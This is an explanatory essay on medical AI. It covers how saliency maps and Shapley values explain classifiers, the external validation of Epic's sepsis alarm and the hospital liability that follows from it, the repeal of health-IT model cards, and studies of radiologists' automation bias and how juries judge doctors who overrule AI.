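In the first example this gives 3.6 and −1.2, which add up to the score of 2.4. The result depends on the baseline, and no baseline is obviously right for an X-ray, where black means air. DeGrave and colleagues averaged over many baselines, all X-rays of people without COVID-19. Another method, Grad-CAM, takes gradients at the last layer that retains information about position in the image, so it produces coarse blobs instead of speckled pixels.

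### How Shapley values share out the credit

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide winnings among players who had earned them together. When the method is applied to a model, the inputs are the players and the output is the winnings. The software reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much the output changes at each step, and averages each input's contribution over every possible order.

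Suppose a model gives a risk of 10% when it knows nothing about a patient, 20% if it knows only that he has a fever, 30% if it knows only that there is a shadow on his lung, and 60% if it knows both. If the fever comes first, it adds 10 points and the shadow then adds 40. If the shadow comes first, it adds 20 and the fever adds 30. On average the fever contributes 20 points and the shadow 30, and together they account for the rise from 10% to 60%. For n inputs the formula is

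φᵢ = Σ [|A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n!] × [v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A)],

where A runs through every set of inputs that does not contain i, and v(A) is the output when the model knows only the inputs in A. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before i.

This is more principled than a gradient but much slower. Dividing an image into just 20 regions gives more than a million sets to try, so the usual software, SHAP, approximates the values, often from a random sample of sets. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that two runs on the same case can then identify different inputs as important. A network also cannot leave a region out, so the software has to fill the gap, for example with grey or an average of other images, and the choice of filling may change the result.

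### Two models that agree on every patient

Even an exact calculation may not give a doctor what she wants. Suppose x₁ is 1 if an X-ray shows a shadow on the lung and 0 if not, x₂ is 1 if it shows the metal token and 0 if not, and the two are always equal in a hospital's data. One model computes 2x₁ and another computes x₁ + x₂. Both output 2 for every patient with a shadow and 0 for everyone else, so no test on that hospital's patients can tell the models apart.

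The gradient of a model of this kind is its list of weights, so the gradient attributions are (2, 0) for the first model and (1, 1) for the second. For a patient with a shadow, Shapley values that replace a missing input with zero match these attributions. For the same patient with the same score, a doctor using the first model would learn that the score was due entirely to the shadow, and a doctor using the second would learn that half of it was due to a piece of metal. Each explanation describes its own model correctly. The training data didn't favor either model, so the random starting weights may have determined which one training produced.

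At a hospital without tokens, the first model still gives a patient with a shadow a score of 2, but the second gives only 1. The attribution (1, 1) can alert a developer to this difference, which no internal accuracy figure could do. But this depends on how the software fills in missing inputs. If it infers them from patterns in the data, revealing the shadow also reveals the token, so the two inputs get equal credit in both models, even though the first model does not use the token.

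### Testing the explanations

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a simple test of whether a heat map reflects what a network has learned. The test replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and checks whether the map changes. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, produced almost the same map from the randomized network as from the trained one.

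Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The plus and minus signs in the map became random almost as soon as the researchers began scrambling the network, but a viewer could still see the photographed bird in the map after they had scrambled much of the network.

In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, so a network could only memorise its examples and did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. People tend to find a crisp outline of a lung convincing, but it may reflect only the edges in the image and not how the classifier reached its answer.

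These results are less damning than many summaries suggest, since the simplest method passed. The test itself is also open to dispute. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. Guided backpropagation also passed when the pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method compared passed on a simple artificial dataset. However, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, notes that the methods that failed had done well on other common measures of quality. Nobody knows what the correct map for a real X-ray looks like, so every test of this kind is indirect.

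In a 2022 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Adriel Saporta and colleagues measured how well seven heat-map methods picked out the visible signs of disease that radiologists had outlined on chest X-rays. A separate group of radiologists did the same task as a benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven did significantly worse than the benchmark radiologists, and Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on small or irregularly shaped abnormalities. When a heat map highlights the wrong area, a doctor looking at it can't tell whether the map misrepresents the network or correctly shows that the network uses the wrong part of the image.

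Specialists often disagree with the heat maps. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 study of staff trained to interpret X-rays, participants disagreed with the heat map 45.8% of the time and agreed with it perfectly 22.2% of the time.

### Whether explanations help doctors catch errors

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent enough for clinicians to review. This assumes that clinicians will recognise bad reasoning when they see it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested that assumption in an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states and gave them descriptions and chest X-rays of real patients with acute respiratory failure. The participants had to judge whether the cause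 was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

Participants first diagnosed two patients without help and were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw six more patients together with a model's predictions. The model was reasonably accurate for three of these patients and deliberately biased for the other three. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes one biased model that gave patients a high probability of pneumonia if they were 80 or older. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to see heat maps as well. The heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which gave attentive participants a clue that something was wrong.

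| Change in accuracy, percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased predictions reduced accuracy much more than the accurate ones improved it, and the heat maps did not clearly help. The difference of about two points in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse with heat maps to 7.2 points better, so the experiment does not rule out a moderate benefit. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall in arguing that developers should rely on verification instead of explanations. That may be good advice, but the figure does not show that the explanations made the fall worse, because accuracy fell further without them.

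In a 2024 randomised experiment, reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions with the help of an AI score, and half of them also saw a heat map. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports that the radiologists with heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate. They were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

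The task probably explains much of the difference. A lesion is visible in a particular place, so a radiologist can look at the coloured spot and see whether one is there. Jabbour's participants were mostly not radiologists, and they had to infer from a highlighted bone that the model was using the patient's age.

Later evidence is mixed too. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, includes 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Another 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. Most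 of the gain came from the prediction, and when the heat map led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

Doctors' own opinions are a poor guide to how explanations affect them. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, and 88% thought it important that AI explains its diagnosis. Yet half of the participants trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) used a simulation with 220 physicians to compare explanations of a single output with explanations of how the model works in general. The type of explanation changed both the physicians' accuracy and their trust in the AI, even when they were not aware of it.

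Doctors most need a warning when a classifier makes an error at a new hospital, but such errors have had little study. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) points out that many of these errors are silent, because the network gives wrong outputs with as much confidence as right ones. As of November 2026, its authors knew of no earlier test of whether explanations reveal individual errors at a new hospital better than the network's confidence score.

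### False reassurance and finding faults

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current methods cannot explain a decision about an individual patient well enough for a doctor to rely on the explanation, and that hospitals should rely on thorough validation instead. At best, a heat map shows where in the image the important information was, not how the network used it. If the bright area covers part of the lung, the network may have responded to signs of pneumonia there, or to something irrelevant in the same place. People tend to assume that it responded to whatever they would have looked for, so a map that highlights the lung reassures them whether or not the output is right.

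*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* accepts that explanations cannot justify an opaque model's output or reliably reveal shortcuts. It argues that they can still help a doctor tell right outputs from wrong ones, as in the lung lesion experiment, and give her evidence to justify her own decision. It adds that other kinds of AI advice also carry a risk of over-reliance.

Developers have a stronger case than doctors for using these methods. DeGrave and colleagues found the left-right markers with the help of heat maps, and accuracy figures alone would not have shown them where to look. But they had many images, could change one thing at a time, and could run the network again to test each suspicion. Janizek told the Allen School that a system may seem sound on a few X-rays and that its problems emerge only across many. A doctor has one patient and one map, and usually no way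 to test the effect of swapping a marker. Evidence that explanations help developers audit a system therefore does not show that they help doctors at the bedside.

When a doctor tells a court she checked the heat map, the court should not treat the map as a second opinion, because it comes from the same network as the output. If the map led her to look again at a spot on the lung and she saw a tumour there, her own reading of the image is a real check, which she can defend as doctors always have. If she only noted that the colours fell in a sensible place, she had little more reason to trust the output than before. A hospital that bought the software because it came with heat maps would still need evidence that it is accurate on the hospital's own patients.

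### What researchers can see inside a network

Heat maps are meant to show which inputs matter to a network, largely without examining its internal workings. Another line of research studies what the individual units, or neurons, respond to. For years the standard view was that most neurons mix unrelated concepts and could not be interpreted individually, so researchers trained additional networks to separate the concepts.

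Two publications challenge that view. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons are understandable as they are. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

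If this holds for medical networks, developers could search for a neuron that responds to metal tokens or chest tubes, instead of waiting for a heat map to highlight the corner of an image. But knowing what each neuron does would still not tell a doctor why the network produced a particular output. The score for one patient comes from many neurons acting together, and the network that Zech and colleagues used, small by current standards, had 6,963,081 adjustable numbers. To explain the score, someone would have to trace which neurons mattered in that case and summarize their effects briefly enough for a doctor to read between patients, without leaving out any faulty step.

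Even a perfect account of the network's calculation would be limited to what is in the image. It could show that the network responded to a hazy patch in the lower left lung and not to the token. But haze there can be pneumonia, fluid or a collapsed part of the lung, and the doctor needs the patient's temperature, blood tests and history to find out which.

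## A hospital sepsis alarm and the duty to test before relying

A sepsis alarm, too, works from temperatures, blood tests and medical histories. Sepsis develops when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and about one in three patients who die in American hospitals have it. Early antibiotics and fluids improve a patient's chances. But the first symptoms are vague, so software that recognised sepsis a few hours before doctors did could save many lives.

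Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model gives every hospital patient a score from 0 to 100, updates it every 15 or 20 minutes, and can alert staff when the score crosses a threshold. Epic developed it from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Adoption was easy because 56% of US hospitals and health systems already used Epic's records, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic told customers that the model was highly accurate, but Karandeep Singh, who chaired a University of Michigan committee on machine learning, found that nobody independent had checked that claim.

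The model was simple, but it was opaque because it was proprietary. It used logistic regression, the method that the pneumonia researchers chose because they could correct it. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic said customers had "complete transparency" into the model. But a hospital could not have learned how often the alerts were right from the formula's weights alone.

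### What the Michigan test found

Singh and colleagues ran that check on their own hospital's records and published it in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers identified sepsis with criteria close to those federal agencies use, and compared each patient's highest score before sepsis began with what happened later. The AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

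At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, the results work out as follows for every 1,000 admissions.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The alarm caught 22 of 66 sepsis patients, a sensitivity of 33%. Of its 181 alerts, 159 were false, so its positive predictive value was 12%. If staff knew nothing else about a patient, the chance of sepsis was 6.6%. An alert raised that to 12%, and the absence of an alert lowered it only to 5.4%.

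Doctors had already recognised many of these patients. Only about five of the 22 flagged patients had not received antibiotics in time (before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards). The alarm might have helped those five, which amounts to nearly 40 alerts per patient. Of the 44 patients it missed, about 26 received timely antibiotics, which left about 18 whom neither the software nor the doctors caught in time.

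The results differed from Epic's because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients, because hospitals bill differently and clinicians miss cases.

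### What a nurse can learn from one alert

A nurse who sees an alert can and should examine the patient. But examining one patient cannot give her the figures in the table, which describe a thousand. Often she cannot even tell whether the alert was right, because establishing whether a patient had sepsis may take days, and by then he may be on another ward.

Keeping a tally would not help the nurse much. If she followed up 20 alerts, she would expect two or three true cases from this alarm and about five from an alarm twice as good, but either could easily produce three or four by chance. Her tally would also leave out the missed patients, since the software displays nothing when it misses someone. Finding them means starting from the patients who turned out to have sepsis and looking up their earlier scores, which requires data that the hospital has but a nurse on a shift does not.

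### An alarm that followed the doctors

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) asked whether the model gave doctors any information they did not already have. They measured its accuracy three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, each time discarding more of the later scores. The last row uses only scores from before anyone had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe sepsis.

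| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Since 4.9% of these patients had sepsis, a patient flagged in the last row was no more likely than average to have it. This is probably because the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score rose once a doctor suspected an infection. As with asthma in the pneumonia data, the records reflected the doctors' decisions as well as the patients' illnesses. Any model can be expected to be less accurate early in a stay, when it has less data. But in 85% of the sepsis cases, a sign of treatment came before the patient met the criteria, so for most patients an alert would have been useful only during the period when the model did no better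 than guessing.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in two county emergency departments in Texas, where the median warning time was zero minutes.

### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic objected that the Michigan researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It said a higher threshold would spare ward doctors and nurses many false alerts, and that each health system had to find its own balance. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed, the same group given above as five per 1,000.

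The point about thresholds is correct in general, but it does not refute the study's findings. The threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. Raising it would have reduced false alerts, but the model would have missed even more sepsis cases than the two-thirds it already missed. The AUC of 0.63 does not depend on a threshold, because it measures how well the model ranks patients by risk.

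In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses boosted trees. Each hospital trains it on its own past patients. It is harder to interpret than the first version but more accurate. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same places. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before doctors had shown signs of suspecting sepsis.

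Most alerts were still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. To catch one case in the next 12 hours, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. Some patients also got no usable score in time, because the model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, this limitation excluded 30% of sepsis cases from the study.

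Suppliers and hospitals can choose among several accurate performance figures for the same software. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 for the model's second version when each hospital stay counts once, and 0.62 when each prediction counts separately. In the per-stay calculation, a high score at any time before sepsis counts in the model's favor. The per-prediction calculation is closer to the situation of a nurse deciding whether to act on the score in front of her.

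Warning times also depend on the definition of sepsis. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition on which many models are trained. Software that gives three hours' warning of Sepsis-3 may therefore alert doctors later than they would want to start antibiotics.

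### Whether alarms have saved lives

An accurate alert benefits patients only if somebody acts on it and the action helps. The best-known evidence comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. In 2022 Roy Adams, Suchi Saria and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* on five hospitals where it had monitored about 590,000 patients. Among 6,877 sepsis patients whom it flagged before they received antibiotics, those whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours had an in-hospital death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the rest, after adjustment for how ill the patients were.

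However, every patient in that comparison had an alert. The study shows that patients did better when clinicians responded quickly, but it cannot separate the effect of the software from whatever made clinicians respond quickly. A clinician may confirm an alert sooner because the ward is quiet or because she is good at recognising sepsis, and either might help her patients even without the software. A trial that gave alerts for some patients and withheld them for others would be stronger evidence. Saria also founded a company that sells the system.

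Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues ran a small trial of this kind on Epic's first version, despite its poor AUC. They randomised 598 emergency patients at the MetroHealth hospital in Cleveland and published the results in 2022. With alerts going to doctors and pharmacists, the median wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital. Involving the pharmacists may have mattered as much as the score. Another study found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced an alert based on the model. But Dutta, McMurry and colleagues note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) that the hospital may have begun to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate by itself. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the second version reduces deaths.

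### What an institution has to check

Dutta and colleagues report a thorough local validation. Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in New England, trained the second version of the model on about 250,000 of its own patient encounters. It then ran the model for nearly six months on 198,494 new encounters, storing the scores without showing them to clinicians. Hiding the scores matters because an alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Some definitions of sepsis include those orders, so a model already in use can help make its own predictions come true. The AUC was 0.89, 0.94 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used.

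A smaller hospital can learn a good deal from less data. If its staff reviewed 100 alerts by hand and found 12 true cases, the real share of true alerts would probably lie between 7% and 20%. If they looked up the earlier scores of 50 patients treated for sepsis and found that 17 had triggered an alert, the sensitivity would probably lie between 22% and 48%. Either result would show a problem with a brochure that promised high accuracy.

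The hospital then has to choose a threshold, and it cannot copy one from elsewhere. These were the scores at which the second version caught 60% of sepsis cases in Wong and colleagues' study:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold of 37, its alarm would have missed many more patients with sepsis. The right threshold also depends on how many alerts the staff can handle. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 would have caught 82% of cases but flagged more than a fifth of all encounters, and about eight in nine of those flags would have been false alarms.

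A model that works when a hospital installs it can get worse as patients, treatments or record-keeping change. Engineers call this drift. In an extreme example, daily alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model rose by 43% at 24 American hospitals in the early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020. It could act quickly because it had a committee that was responsible for the model and had the authority to stop it.

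Drift is usually slower and harder to see. Dutta and colleagues recalculated the AUC every week and found no decline, but they had thousands of sepsis cases. Suppose a small hospital treats 20 sepsis cases a month and its alarm normally catches 12. The alarm would catch eight or fewer about once every year and a half by chance alone, so one bad month is weak evidence of drift. The hospital could track the share of patients who trigger alerts, which changes at once and can be measured without knowing the final diagnoses, or it could pool its results with other hospitals.

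### When the hospital itself is negligent

A hospital can be liable to a patient in two ways. Under vicarious liability, it is responsible for its employees' negligence, even if its managers did nothing wrong. Under direct liability, which American courts often call corporate negligence, it is responsible for its own. Direct liability suits the sepsis alarm better, because a nurse who could not have discovered the alarm's error rate was hardly careless in not knowing it.

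American courts began to develop hospitals' direct liability in *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), in which a college football player lost his leg after a hospital failed to ensure that nurses checked it often enough and that a specialist saw it. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that hospitals must maintain safe and adequate facilities and equipment, select competent doctors, oversee everyone who practises medicine there, and adopt and enforce adequate rules for patient care. A hospital that uses untested software could breach the first or last of these duties. Not every state recognises the doctrine in this form. English law also allows claims about a hospital's own systems. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a hospital was liable after a receptionist wrongly told a man with a head injury that he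 would wait four or five hours, and he went home.

In *Thompson*, the court required the patient to show that the hospital knew, or should have known, of the defect that harmed her. The words "should have known" make ignorance a weak defence when a cheap test would have revealed the problem. Without them, a hospital would be safest if it never tested its software, because a bad result would count as knowledge. Ignorance has become a weaker defence since 2021, when the Michigan results made national news. Yet in August 2025, according to Epic, more than 100 organisations still used the first version of its model.

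A hospital might answer that others did not test either. In *Health Affairs* in 2025, Paige Nong and colleagues reported that 61% of US hospitals with predictive models had evaluated their accuracy on local data, so a hospital that had not was in a large minority. Outside medicine, following custom has long been an incomplete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios that would have warned of a storm, although few tugs had them. Courts have deferred more to custom in judging doctors' clinical decisions. But deciding whether to measure an alarm's accuracy is closer to a decision about equipment, so a court has less reason to defer to custom. How much testing is enough should depend on the hospital's means, but even a small hospital could probably review 100 alerts.

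Many claims would still fail because the patient could not prove causation. If the alarm missed a patient with sepsis, the hospital could argue that she would have been no better off without it. She would have to show that reliance on the alarm changed her care, for example because a nurse skipped a check or because the hospital had replaced manual screening with the software. A patient whose true alert went unanswered could argue that the staff had learned to ignore alerts because so many were false.

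Some of this is easier to prove than in most AI cases because hospitals can store every score with its time. An expert can then work out when a lower threshold would have produced an alert, without building a better model. The claimant would also need medical evidence that treatment at that hour would probably have saved the patient. A supplier's contract may shift liability towards the people using the software, but it does not cancel the hospital's duty to its patients.

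### Federal rules on what suppliers must disclose

Federal rules briefly gave American hospitals some of the information they need for these checks. In December 2023 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) introduced what it called the first transparency requirements for predictive algorithms in certified health record software. Certified software supports more than 96% of US hospitals (HHS, 2023). Suppliers had to comply from 31 December 2024.

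The rule covered predictive tools, including sepsis alarms, that a developer supplied as part of its certified software. It was separate from the Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), developers had to give users access to 31 "source attributes" for each tool. These included who built and paid for it, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, its performance, and how the developer had validated it and would maintain it. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

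The department then proposed to abolish these "model cards", as officials called them. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* lists the department's reasons as a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The final rule, HTI-5, came out in October 2026 and removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria, rather than the 34 proposed. But, as Pennic (2026) reported in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, it still eliminates the model cards, along with the risk management duty. Most of the rule takes effect on 27 December 2026, and the rest on 1 January 2027.

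Officials had reason to doubt that model cards would be useful, because a card would not have exposed the weakness of Epic's first version. Epic already gave customers an information sheet reporting an AUC of at least 0.76, which was correct under Epic's definition of sepsis. A specialist who read that Epic had counted sepsis as starting when doctors responded to it might have been suspicious, but most readers would have noticed only that the AUC was respectable. No supplier's card could state the model's accuracy at a hospital where nobody had yet tested it.

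The cards were more useful as a starting point for the hospital's own test, because they specified which patients the model was meant for and which definition of the disease to check. A hospital can still demand these facts before it signs a contract, although a small one has little bargaining power with the company that runs its medical records. The repeal does not change what negligence law requires, and a hospital that never asked for them may struggle to persuade a jury that it took reasonable care.

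## Radiologists who disagree with AI, and how juries judge them

A hospital can measure how often an AI alarm is right, but a doctor must decide whether to trust it for a particular patient. Radiologists often face this decision because AI is more established in radiology than in other areas of medicine. In the United States, a jury may later have to decide whether a radiologist who overruled the software was careless, and researchers have begun to test how jurors would judge such cases.

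### A screening trial with 105,934 women

The strongest evidence that AI can help radiologists comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. The standard method there is double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). The MASAI trial randomly assigned women to double reading or to screening supported by AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

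Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading, according to the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

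The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one, or within two years of the last screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% lower with AI, as headlines reported, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse, and the 18% upper limit narrowly met that goal.

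The trial tested the software together with the people using it, unlike a validation study of the software alone. A hospital that copied the Swedish arrangement for similar patients would have good grounds for relying on it, even if nobody there could explain how the software scores a mammogram.

### When the software is wrong

The average result does not show what happens to patients when the software is wrong about them. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. What appeared to be an AI system suggested a grade for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

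| Radiologists | Correct grades when AI was right | Correct grades when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion* points out that the AI was simulated. Its error rate was also high. Nobody graded the mammograms without the AI's suggestions, so the experiment does not show how many mistakes the radiologists would have made without them.

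*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared readers' performance with and without a real commercial AI product. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone, then again with AI six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they also stopped to look at slightly fewer places per second. But the readers did better with AI on 14 healthy women whom it wrongly flagged, and their specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

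Experience seems to protect radiologists more when AI flags something falsely than when it fails to flag something. A small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), fits this pattern. When AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable dropped from 63.3% to 23.3%. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and did not change for very experienced readers.

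AI can cause such errors and still improve screening overall. Suppose the software flags 85 of 100 cancers, and the percentages from Taib and colleagues apply to the other 15. Radiologists would find about 11 of those 15 working alone, but about six after seeing that the software had flagged nothing. The software would still do more good than harm if it helped them find more than five extra cancers among the 85. The MASAI results suggest that AI does more good than harm in practice, but some women whose cancers go unnoticed would have been better off without it.

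### Two experiments with mock jurors

If such a patient sues, what the AI displayed may affect the verdict. Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues tested this in a 2025 *NEJM AI* experiment. They gave 1,334 American adults a short account of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Participants answered one question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" (quoted in Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). A "no" counted as siding with the patient.

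The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the story. The table gives the share of participants who sided with the patient, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

| Version | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also found nothing; 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
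| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found the abnormality; 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants judged a radiologist more harshly when she missed something the AI had found than when she had worked without AI. Agreeing with the AI did not clearly help her unless participants also learned how rarely its negative results were wrong. Learning the error rates made a large difference in the brain bleed case, but in the lung cancer case it lowered the figures by only six or seven points, which could be chance with about 130 people in each group.

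In a second experiment, reported in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026), 282 participants judged the case of a 50-year-old man with signs of a stroke. Doctors needed a brain scan to check for bleeding before giving him t-PA, a drug that makes bleeding worse. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist saw no bleed, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage after receiving the drug. In one version, she read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, and 74.7% of participants (106 of 142) found that she had breached her duty. In the other, she read it without AI and then again with the AI's result. Her conclusion was the same, but only 52.9% (74 of 140) found a breach.

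In the double-reading version, the radiologist looked twice and also formed an opinion before seeing the flag. The experiment cannot show which of these changes mattered to participants. Carey suggests in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* that they punished the single reader for seeming to rubber-stamp the AI, but that cannot be right, since she had rejected its finding. They may have thought she had not looked hard enough.

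### What a short story can reveal about a trial

Researchers use invented cases because real ones are hard to study. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains that most malpractice suits settle out of court and the rest take years. With invented cases, researchers can also randomly assign participants to different versions and attribute a difference between groups to the detail they changed.

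Jurors at a trial would have much more to consider than participants in these experiments had. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that, before reading the 2026 case, participants learned that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use in the circumstances. In court, experts for both sides would testify about what that standard means and argue over how visible the bleed was. The percentages in these experiments therefore poorly predict how often patients would win. The differences between versions of the case are more informative, though strong expert evidence might shrink them.

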